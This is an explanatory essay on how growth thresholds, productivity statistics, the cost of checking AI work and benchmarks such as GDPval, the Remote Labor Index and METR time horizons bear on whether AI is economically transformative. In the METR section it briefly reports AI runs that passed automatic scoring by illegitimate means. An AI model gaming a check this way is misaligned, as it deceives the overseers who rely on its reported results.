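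People surveyed at three AI conferences in 2018 estimated when it would be feasible for AI to do a given percentage of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. The survey counted tasks because AI might do half of a lawyer's work without replacing any lawyers. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of all paid tasks. Far fewer than a fifth of the world's workers had lost their jobs to AI, so the survey's measure of ability is different from the economic impact in the definition.

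Like Karnofsky's alternative, any threshold for a share of tasks must specify the date of the tasks it counts. A 2024 draft of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's research agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, notes that machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the tasks that people did in 1800. People moved on to other tasks, many of which nobody in 1800 could have foreseen.

### Levels and rates of growth

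At a constant annual growth rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. Over a few decades, small differences in the rate lead to very large differences in output.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Output after 20 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 16 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 38 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 190 |

After 20 years, an economy growing at the top of Cotra's range would be five times as large as one growing at the bottom. In the most extreme scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), growth reaches 15% by 2030. They call this transformative, and it would meet Nadella's test but not Cotra's.

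A higher level of output is different from a higher rate of growth. Suppose that AI eventually makes the economy twice as large as it would otherwise have been, and then stops improving. If the gain arrives evenly over 20 years, an economy that would have grown by 3% a year grows by about 6.6% instead, then returns to 3%, and never reaches 10%. If the same gain arrives over three years, the economy grows by about 30% a year, which is enough to meet Cotra's threshold. People end up equally rich in both cases, but they have less time to adapt in the second.

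Even a much larger gain can fall short of the higher thresholds. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes scenarios in which transformative AI raises annual US output more than tenfold within 20 years. A tenfold rise over 20 years averages about 12% a year, well below Cotra's range. Yet it would be half as large as the twentyfold rise in living standards that Korinek estimates advanced economies have experienced since the industrial revolution.

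An economy can also reach a high growth rate without reaching a high level of output. A single year of 30% growth followed by a return to 3% would leave output only about 26% higher than if growth had stayed at 3%. That year would count as explosive growth under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, although its effect would be far smaller than that of an industrial revolution.

Cotra's threshold also depends on her choice to preserve the ratio between the old and new growth rates rather than the difference. The industrial revolution raised growth from 0.1% to 1% a year, a tenfold increase but a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. If she had preserved the difference, AI would need to raise world growth only from about 3% to about 4%. The ratio is the better choice if what matters is how fast people's circumstances change, since the industrial revolution cut the time output took to double from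 roughly 700 years to 70. The difference is more relevant to how rich people eventually become, because one extra percentage point, sustained for 200 years, makes an economy about seven times as large.

Growth is a reasonable measure of economic transformation, but it would miss some other kinds of transformation. AI might settle who governs a country and how, while the country's economy grows by only 1% a year for 150 years. AI-powered surveillance, Karnofsky's example, could change politics permanently while making everybody poorer. Cotra acknowledges in a footnote to her report that AI could be transformative without affecting growth in the way her definition describes.

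### Crediting AI with growth

A growth threshold requires AI to cause the growth, and growth usually has several causes. By some estimates, the world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. In recent decades it would have grown much less without software, but the same is true of electricity, oil and mass education. If every such cause gets full credit for the growth, software may already have brought about a change as large as the industrial revolution. A stricter test that credits only a technology sufficient to produce the growth by itself would probably exclude every technology so far.

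A more practical approach is to compare actual growth with an estimate of what growth would have been without AI. The estimate can be rough if the acceleration is very large. If world growth jumped from 3% to 30% soon after businesses adopted a new kind of AI, it would hardly matter whether growth without AI would have been 2% or 5%. Competing explanations would be weak, because no other technology has made the world economy grow nearly that fast.

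Small accelerations are much harder to explain, and the United States has recently had one. Chad Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, calculates that output per hour grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. He doubts that AI started the acceleration, because growth picked up when investment in AI was still small and Americans were changing jobs and founding businesses at unusually high rates after the pandemic. AI may have begun to contribute since then.

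Syverson also checked whether productivity had improved most in the sectors that use AI most, as it should have if AI is raising productivity. He found that it had, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. The weakness was largely due to retail, where productivity accelerated sharply although few retailers had adopted AI. Leaving retail out more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson concedes that doing so would be statistically risky. Even a strong correlation would not prove that AI caused the gains, since well-run and fast-growing industries may adopt AI sooner.

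Korinek has proposed measuring AI's share of the economy directly. In his keynote at the Bank of England in June 2026, he described work with Patrick McKelvey that separates all AI-related output from everything else, which it treats as the "human" economy. Economists can then see how fast the AI sector is growing, but the problem of attribution remains. If a heating engineer uses AI to plan her rounds and fits one more boiler a day, the extra boilers count as part of the human economy, even though AI helped her install them.

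### Output missing from the statistics

GDP mostly measures what people pay for, so it can understate the effect of a technology that makes things cheap or free. If translators sell a million translations a year at $100 each, they add $100 million to output. If a free AI service then provides ten million translations a year, people get ten times as many, but the translation industry's contribution to GDP may fall to almost nothing.

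In a chapter that Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek summarise in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Diane Coyle and John Poquiz argue that GDP leaves out free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. Korinek, Jones and colleagues note that most of the benefit of using AI at home is also outside GDP. Someone who asks an AI model to explain a medical letter or plan a holiday may save hours that nobody records as output. At work, much of what people produce has no obvious unit. Martin Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in a report quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2024), expect official statistics to capture only part of AI's effect because the output of knowledge workers is hard to measure.

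Falling prices also make measured growth depend increasingly on whatever AI has not yet made cheap, even when statisticians measure the prices correctly. If a service that accounts for 10% of spending becomes 90% cheaper and people buy no more of it, its share falls to about 1%. If people later buy twice as much, total output rises by only about 1%. This is a sensible way to value the additional purchases, which are worth little to the people making them.

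Syverson describes another distortion, the productivity J-curve, which he studied with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock. When a company pays its staff to reorganise their work around AI, statisticians count their hours but not the improved organisation they create, so measured productivity falls below true productivity. Years later, the reorganised company produces more, and measured productivity rises above true productivity because nobody recorded the earlier work as an investment. The three economists found that, for other technologies, the understatement could last well over a decade and the cumulative error could exceed 10%.

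These are serious criticisms of GDP as a measure of well-being, but they do little to support a claim that AI has met one of the growth thresholds. An error that builds up to 15% over ten years is about 1.4 percentage points a year. Even if true growth were twice the measured rate of 3%, it would be well short of 10%. Unmeasured output could change whether a threshold has been met only if the threshold is low, such as a rise of one percentage point in growth.

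### Capable AI in a slow economy

The economy may also take years to respond to a technology that could transform it. Well before the current generation of AI, *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) described a contradiction between astonishing new technologies and weak productivity statistics. Nadella expected the main difficulty in deploying AI to be changing how companies work. He gave the example of forecasting at a multinational company before email and spreadsheets, when employees sent figures by fax and office memo.

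Slow adoption makes it hard to interpret statistics that show little economic effect. Korinek, Jones and colleagues find that AI has so far had relatively muted effects on the labour market, although its use has grown rapidly. They think this is consistent both with AI's effects remaining small and with the very beginning of an extreme transformation. In their scenarios, most of the difference between the two appears only after 2027.

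In his keynote, Korinek set out the order in which he expects the signs of rapid AI-driven growth to appear. First, money, chips, energy and skilled people flow into AI, and AI's abilities advance quickly. Later, progress in other sciences speeds up and the relative value of mental work falls. Rapid economic growth comes last. If he is right, a growth threshold would be met only after the other signs had appeared. The 2024 draft of the research agenda accordingly recommends tracking many indicators together, including computing power, energy use, wages, share prices and interest rates, and predicts no sharp boundary in any of them.

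Cotra's assumption of full profitable use avoids penalising AI for slow adoption, but it also means that official statistics cannot confirm the result. They can confirm that growth has reached Nadella's threshold, but only some time afterwards, because early estimates are revised. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate of the annual rate of productivity growth for that quarter on 5 November. Five weeks later the bureau raised the figure from 3.6% to 4.9%.

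### The American economy in late 2026

That revised figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), is the highest since 2020. Output of US businesses outside farming also grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, while hours worked did not change. For one quarter, growth in this part of the economy almost reached the 5% that Nadella suggested for developed countries.

Productivity growth looks much more ordinary over longer periods. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, and it has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% on average since 1947. Syverson notes that it grew by nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, when businesses were adopting computers and the internet. Manufacturing productivity has risen by only 0.3% a year since 2019.

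A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, and that share had stopped rising. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

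| Threshold | What it requires | Closest figure for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | World growth of 20–30% a year, if people use AI wherever it is profitable | World growth of about 2–3% a year, with partial use |
| Nadella | World growth of 10% a year, or 5% in developed countries | US business output up 2.7% a year since 2019 |
| Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal | Growth in total factor productivity three to five times the historical average | US labour productivity up 2.3% a year since 2019, about the same as the average since 1947 |
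| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | AI replacing people in at least half of useful work | A quarter of US businesses using AI, and unemployment of 4.0% |

The economy has not met any of the growth thresholds. Low unemployment alone does not prove that AI has also missed the threshold for work. Syverson points out that workers who lose their jobs to a technology can move elsewhere, as farm workers moved into factories and later generations moved into services. But if displaced workers had found other jobs, AI's output would be added to theirs. If AI had taken over half of all work and the people it displaced had found equally productive jobs, output per hour would have roughly doubled. It has risen by about 17% since late 2019. Since there has been neither mass unemployment nor a productivity boom, AI cannot have replaced people in anything close to half of useful work.

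AI may come closer to passing the test if we compare increases in growth in percentage points instead of ratios. US productivity growth has risen by 0.8 points since the previous business cycle, close to the 0.9 points by which Cotra thinks world growth rose during the industrial revolution. But AI probably caused only part of the US increase, which has lasted less than seven years, while the increase that began with the industrial revolution has lasted two centuries. Syverson calculates that ten years of growth at 2.2% instead of 1.5% would make people 7% richer.

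Cotra's threshold is the hardest to judge, because AI might do much more if people used it wherever it was profitable. One could make a crude estimate by crediting AI with the entire 0.8-point acceleration and multiplying by four, since only a quarter of businesses use AI. That gives about three extra points of growth a year, far less than Cotra requires. The true figure could be higher, because businesses that have adopted AI may use it for only a few of their tasks, and newer models can do more than those reflected in the existing figures.

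AI can make major intellectual advances without adding much to measured output. OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but consumers do not buy proofs. National accounts usually value basic research at what it costs, so a proof that AI finds cheaply may add less to GDP than one that takes a team of mathematicians ten years. A proof's economic value depends on whether engineers eventually build something with it. A model that can prove famous theorems may also be able to do a great deal of ordinary paid work. The latest productivity figures contain little evidence either way about the newest models, because OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks before the third quarter ended.

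## Speed and low cost as a substitute for missing abilities

Growth thresholds measure what AI adds to economic output, regardless of which tasks it cannot do. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended this way of judging AI on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, when he criticised a paper by Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. Sanders replied at length. They argued mostly about brains, chips and the risk of war, but Christiano also objected to the question the paper tried to answer.

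### Christiano's argument from human limits

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had multiplied together the probabilities of several conditions for AGI and arrived at 0.4%. Christiano thought that some of their low figures made more sense as estimates of whether AI would be able to do literally every task. He agreed that some task would probably defeat it, but he did not think this mattered much to whether AI would transform the economy. His argument has four steps:

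1. However capable AI becomes, there will probably be some task that it cannot do.
2. There are also tasks that AI can do and people cannot.
3. An AI that concluded from this that people must have slow economic growth would be wrong.
4. People who conclude that AI will bring slow growth, because it cannot do some of the things they do well, are making the same mistake.

Christiano preferred to ask about AI's overall economic impact. He suggested comparing it with the impact of simulated humans available at a given price. A simulated human is a hypothetical program that can do whatever a person's mind can do. Suppose employers could hire such programs for $25 an hour, the price Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used as their threshold. AI would meet Christiano's standard if it changed the economy as much as those programs would, even if it were useless at half of their tasks and far better at the rest.

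The price matters because simulated people at $10,000 an hour would have little effect on the economy, while at ten cents an hour they would replace most office workers. The standard is hard to apply because nobody has observed an economy with simulated people. One estimate of what would happen is Cunningham's calculation, in which 100 million AI workers each replace a person. Christiano thought that AI was much worse than people at learning quickly, but that it would probably be transformative long before it matched them.

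Sanders replied that the contest had set the strict definition, and that he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as people, or for AI that more than doubled world GDP. He expected AI to change life and work enormously and thought the public was unprepared for it. Christiano had already accepted that Open Philanthropy was partly to blame for asking about AGI. He wrote that it could as easily have asked when the world would produce 100,000 times as much electricity, and that he would have raised much the same objections. The two men therefore disagreed less about the future than the "<1% likely" in the paper's title suggests.

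They did disagree about whether intelligence can compensate for poor hardware. Christiano argued that the quality of robot an AI needs depends on how capable the AI is, and that a sufficiently powerful AI could manage with the robot bodies of 2023. Sanders doubted this, pointing out that many people around the world would gladly control robots remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly anyone employs them to do so. This is good evidence that human-level intelligence was not enough to make those robots useful, but weaker evidence about an AI that reacts much faster than a person, which is closer to what Christiano had in mind.

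### What the comparison with people proves

Christiano's comparison shows that AI being unable to do some task does not mean it will have little economic effect. People, for example, cannot multiply two 20-digit numbers in a microsecond, but incomes in Britain and Sweden have risen more than tenfold in 200 years.

This argument does not show that AI's effect will be large. A pocket calculator can also do things that no person can, and its inability to do almost everything else does not prove that its impact is small, but nobody would expect calculators to double the world's output. The argument also applies equally to an AI that fails at one task in 1,000 and one that fails at 999. To estimate AI's impact, we still need to know which tasks it can do, how much they are worth and what it costs to have AI do them.

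People built the economy around their own abilities, so it has never depended on tasks they could not do. But it may depend on some tasks that AI cannot do, such as nursing, so an economy run only by AI might come to a halt. AI does not need to run an economy alone, though, because people can do the tasks it cannot, and Christiano thought this division of labour would only bring large effects sooner.

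### The cost of one accepted result

Suppose a person charges $100 to write a small computer program. An AI charges $1 per attempt, each attempt has a 60% chance of success, and checking the result costs $10. On average it takes 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, attempts to get a program that works, and the employer pays for an attempt and a check each time. So

cost per accepted result = (cost per attempt + cost of checking) ÷ success rate

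which comes to $11 ÷ 0.6, or about $18. The AI fails two times in five, which few employers would tolerate in a programmer, but it costs less than a fifth as much.

If checking costs $70 instead of $10, each accepted program costs $71 ÷ 0.6, or about $118, and the person is cheaper. Making the AI free would reduce this only to about $117. Once checking accounts for most of the cost, a cheaper AI makes almost no difference. For the AI to cost less than the person, the employer needs either an easier way to check or an AI that succeeds more than 71% of the time.

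| Success rate | Cost per result if checking costs $10 | Cost per result if checking costs $70 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $11 | $72 |
| 60% | $18 | $118 |
| 10% | $110 | $710 |
| 1% | $1,100 | $7,100 |

The comparison with $100 is fair only if nobody has to check the person's work. If people get the program right 90% of the time and their work needs the same $70 check, each accepted program from a person costs $170 ÷ 0.9, or about $189, and the AI is once again the cheaper option. Expensive checking therefore puts AI at a disadvantage mainly in jobs where employers already trust people to work unsupervised.

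The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier ones, and that checking catches every failure. An employer can avoid relying on the first assumption by trying the AI once and paying a person to do whatever it gets wrong. With $10 checks, the average cost is $11 for the attempt and check plus 40% of the person's $100 price, or $51. With $70 checks, it is $111. Trying the AI first saves money whenever an attempt and a check together cost less than the success rate multiplied by the person's price, which is $60 in this example.

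AI can also save time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a whole program in one go. An employer who needs the program sooner can run several copies at once. If five copies attempt it independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one will succeed. The five attempts cost $5, and checking them one by one until one passes costs about $16 on average. The total of about $21 is only slightly more than making the attempts in turn would cost.

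Copying saves on training too. Every heating engineer has to learn the trade from scratch, but once a company has trained one AI to do a job, it can run as many copies as it has chips for. A system no better than an ordinary worker could therefore have a very large effect on output.

Copies are most useful when people can divide the work into independent parts. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Suppose a job has ten such steps and an AI has a 60% chance of getting each one right, so it gets all ten right only 0.6% of the time. At $1 a step, with one $10 check at the end, a correct result would cost about $3,300 on average. If someone can check every step for $10 and have the AI repeat the ones it gets wrong, the average cost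 falls to about $183. Cheap attempts can compensate for unreliability even in long jobs, provided that people can find the mistakes along the way.

### When trying again does not help

Repeated attempts do not help if the AI cannot do the task at all, and an average success rate can hide such tasks. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take human experts 90 minutes to three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

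If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, its average success rate is 50%. At the prices above, with $10 checks, the formula then gives a cost of $22 per result. But more attempts don't help on the tasks where GPT-5 always fails, so the cheapest policy is to try twice and then hire a person, who ends up doing about 42% of the tasks. The average cost is then about $58, which is well below the $100 cost of hiring a person for every task but far above the formula's $22.

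Undetected errors are more dangerous, because they make AI look cheaper than it is. Suppose that a check misses one failure in ten. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time, about 6% of the accepted results will be wrong. If it succeeds only 5% of the time, about two-thirds will be wrong. Rerunning a weak system until something passes the check will therefore often produce a mistake that the check cannot detect.

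Some actions also do damage when they fail, and if that damage is expensive, a low price per attempt can't make up for poor reliability. If a botched boiler installation costs $1,000 to put right, an AI-controlled robot with a 60% success rate would cost about $685 per working boiler, even at $1 an attempt and $10 a check. It would have to succeed about 92% of the time to compete with a person who charged $100 and never failed. At a 99% success rate, it would cost about $21 per working boiler.

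In other cases money cannot repair the damage. Sanders told Christiano that he struggled to imagine an algorithm like AlphaZero, which mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on huge numbers of children. He was talking about how AI learns, and he allowed that he might just be failing to imagine it. But the same problem would arise after training, because a system that let a child drown could not make up for it by trying again.

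### Professional tasks

The value of unreliable AI depends on how often it succeeds at real work and how much it costs to check. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) introduced a benchmark that measures AI's success rate on professional tasks. The tasks come from 44 well-paid occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and people in these occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and some take weeks.

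According to Epoch AI, the benchmark has 1,320 tasks, which involve producing work such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. An expert in the same field compares the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and judges whether the AI won, tied or lost. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that the best model in the first results, in September 2025, was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of the time. By December, when Arora (2025) reviewed the benchmark in *GDPVAL*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. Much more capable models have appeared since.

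If an AI succeeds at a seven-hour task 70.9% of the time, each attempt is worth about five hours of an expert's time on average. It makes sense to try the AI first if running it and checking its work costs less than paying an expert for those five hours. For most reports and spreadsheets it probably does, although checking a complicated financial model can take nearly as long as building it. *GDPval* (2026), the conference version of the paper, found that AI with human oversight could be faster and cheaper than experts working alone.

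Graders may prefer work that contains an error they have not noticed, and work that loses may still be good enough to use, so a win or a tie is not quite the same as an acceptable result. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval to go along with real usefulness, but argue that its tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could automate a profession. Somebody still has to decide which report the company needs, find the files and persuade colleagues to act on the report.

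### Freelance projects

AI does much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelance work. Together they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work and more than $140,000 in value (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). The medians are about 11.5 hours and $200 per project, according to Scale AI, which created the index with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

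The best system completed 2.5% of projects to that standard when the index first appeared. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The best rate had risen about sixfold in less than a year. It has probably risen further with the models both companies released in November.

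At a success rate of 15.8%, trying the AI first on every project would probably have lost money. To save money on a $200 project, an attempt and a check would together have to cost less than $32. The Center for AI Safety raised Fable 5's spending limit from the usual $50 per project to $150, because too many attempts would have run out of money at $50. Many attempts must therefore have cost more than $50 even before checking.

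A client who knew in advance which projects the AI could do would get much better value. On projects where it succeeded 90% of the time, an attempt and a check could cost up to $180 and still save money. But the client could not pick out these projects by how long they take a person, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as human working time rose. Models could finish some digital art or coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. An employer has to learn from experience where the AI is reliable, and that experience goes out of date with each new model.

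The index also shows how hard it is to reduce the cost of checking. The Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to act as a judge, which opened both pieces of work and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. After the researchers had calibrated it on older models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted every project that the human evaluators accepted, about 65% of the work it accepted was not good enough. For Opus 4.8, the figure was about 56%.

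For example, one of GPT-5.5's clients wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have been satisfied. To discover the problem, the judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D model, and AI agents are bad at operating professional software.

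AI can still make human checking more productive. In the same tests, a second AI agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. This improved the results. Even a critic that misses many errors can get others fixed before a person checks the work.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures success differently, by asking how long a task AI can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is likely to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each AI attempt the same tasks repeatedly and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

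chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which the model succeeds half the time), and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, tasks must be a quarter as long as *h* for the model to succeed 80% of the time. The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long AI can work unattended, and a model may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

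METR estimates that these horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the best-known growth threshold and now works at METR, predicted that the longest would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Seven weeks later, its successor Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her prediction much too conservative.

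That estimate had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few difficult tasks. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took eight hours or more, and it had measured how long humans took on only five of those. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

The trend in AI time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with allowances for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same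 difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly increases between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so progress from three minutes to 30 was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day's work in any job. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for other valuable work to vary enormously. The people it times are also new to each project, so they take longer than an experienced employee would. Most importantly for the cost of checking, a computer can score the tasks automatically, which is rarely possible in ordinary jobs. Automatic scoring can also fail. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, because the AI had found an illegitimate way to pass.

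In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. He extrapolated METR's measurements to the best models of September 2026 and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. His estimates from the companies' data were 133 and 177 times shorter, or about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Handing over a 12-minute task gains little, since the employee would have to write the instructions and check the result in under 12 minutes to save any time.

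The gap may be smaller than Naam estimates, because METR has not reliably measured horizons as long as 26.7 hours and he inferred that figure from models' scores on a general index of ability. Some of the tasks that employees gave to AI may also have been impossible for anyone, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks. Naam discusses both objections and maintains his conclusion. Even if he has exaggerated the gap tenfold, the models' horizons on the companies' own work would be less than one-thirteenth as long as METR's trend implies.

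METR has been trying to measure this difference. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a wider range of tasks, including some that were much longer than before and others that required judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. AI developers have made the fastest progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers during training, so AI tends to be most reliable at the work that is also easiest to check.

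### Work that falls short of the standard

Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work and held them to the standard it expects of people. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, which means they met about two-thirds of the requirements Epoch had listed for the tasks. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November and reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

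A model that never meets the standard can still save money if its work is nearly good enough. Suppose a person charges $100 to do a task from scratch but $50 to finish the AI's draft. If the AI's attempt costs $1 and checking it costs $10, the total is $61 instead of $100. The formula for the cost of an accepted result omits this saving and so implies that such a model is worthless at any price.

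## Tasks AI cannot do as a limit on its total effect

AI can make many tasks cheaper without transforming the economy if output depends on the tasks it leaves to people. Sanders raised this objection in an online discussion where Christiano criticised his paper. He guessed that OpenAI had about 400 employees, and wrote that if AI automated half of their work, they could do the work of 800. He thought this would be great but not "path-breaking". OpenAI would do far more of the tasks that had become cheap, but with diminishing returns, and progress would then depend on the steps that AI was still bad at.

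Another participant replied that if AI could cheaply do half of all work, the effects would reach far beyond one company and prompt massive investment in AI. Sanders agreed that the economic value would be immense. He still expected AI to need much broader abilities before growth could explode, but he called this argument "squishy" and found it hard to quantify. Economists have models that can quantify it.

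### Cost disease and weak links

Suppose every new heating system takes an hour of factory work and an hour of fitting. If machines make the factory ten times as productive, a system takes 1.1 hours instead of two, so the same workers can supply 82% more of them. A second tenfold improvement cuts the time to 1.01 hours and adds only another 9%. Fitting then accounts for 99% of the labor, up from half. Output can't more than double however productive the factory becomes, because each system still takes an hour to fit.

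When productivity rises in some activities but not others, the lagging activities become relatively expensive and take up a growing share of spending. Growth in the whole economy then slows towards the rate at which those activities improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the lagging tasks "weak links". In the model they apply to AI, every task is essential, and unlimited output of all the others cannot make up for a shortage of one. They take the idea partly from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, one badly done task reduces the value of all the rest.

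If a product works only when all ten steps in making it go right, and each goes right 90% of the time, only 35% of the products work. If AI makes nine of the steps perfect, 90% work, and the remaining step sets the limit. Perfecting that step also becomes more important, because it would now raise the share of working products by ten percentage points, compared with only four before AI.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2019 paper. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary of that paper, bottlenecks may restrain growth even when AI has automated a great deal, but growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

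### How much work AI would have to take over

A simple, purely illustrative model shows how much the remaining tasks matter. In it, an economy has many equally important tasks, labour is the only input, and workers start out spread evenly across the tasks. AI then does a share *s* of the tasks at no cost, and everyone who did them moves to the rest.

The effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, it cannot do so at all, as with making and fitting boilers. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, people use only about 5% more of it relative to the other. Tasks are complements when σ is below 1, and substitutes when it is above 1. The formula for output is

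output = (average of *y*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here *y* is the amount of each task that the economy performs. When σ is below 1, the exponent on *y* is negative, so a task in unlimited supply adds nothing to the average and no longer holds output back. Each remaining task gets 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as many workers as before. Putting both facts into the formula shows that output rises by a factor of

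(1 − *s*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti derive the same exponent for labour productivity when people concentrate on fewer tasks. If σ is 0, the factor is 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), so automating half the work doubles output, as in Sanders's example.

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if σ = 0 (before AI = 1) | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 78% | 4.5 | 8.7 | 21 |
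| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 95% | 20 | 72 | 400 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

A twentyfold rise in output would be about as large as the rise in British and Swedish incomes over the past 200 years. AI would have to take over 95% of tasks to produce it if σ is 0, about 88% if σ is 0.3 and about 78% if σ is 0.5. So AI would not need to match people in every domain, even if σ is 0, the assumption most favourable to Sanders. People could still do work such as fitting boilers and minding toddlers, provided that it made up no more than 5% of tasks.

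But if AI did half of all work, the share that Karnofsky thought would probably be enough, the economy would become only two to four times as large at these elasticities. That is a big change but much smaller than the industrial revolution. He would be right about a twentyfold rise only if tasks could replace one another more easily. At a σ of 0.75, AI would need to do about 53% of tasks to produce that rise.

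History gives some support to the idea that a transformation can leave many tasks to people. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal estimated that machines have taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. If those tasks had become free, the formula would give a fivefold rise in output at a σ of 0 and a 25-fold rise at 0.5. Living standards actually rose about twentyfold. The comparison is loose, since the machines were not free and people took up new tasks, but the rise happened even though machines such as steam engines and tractors never came close to matching people in every domain.

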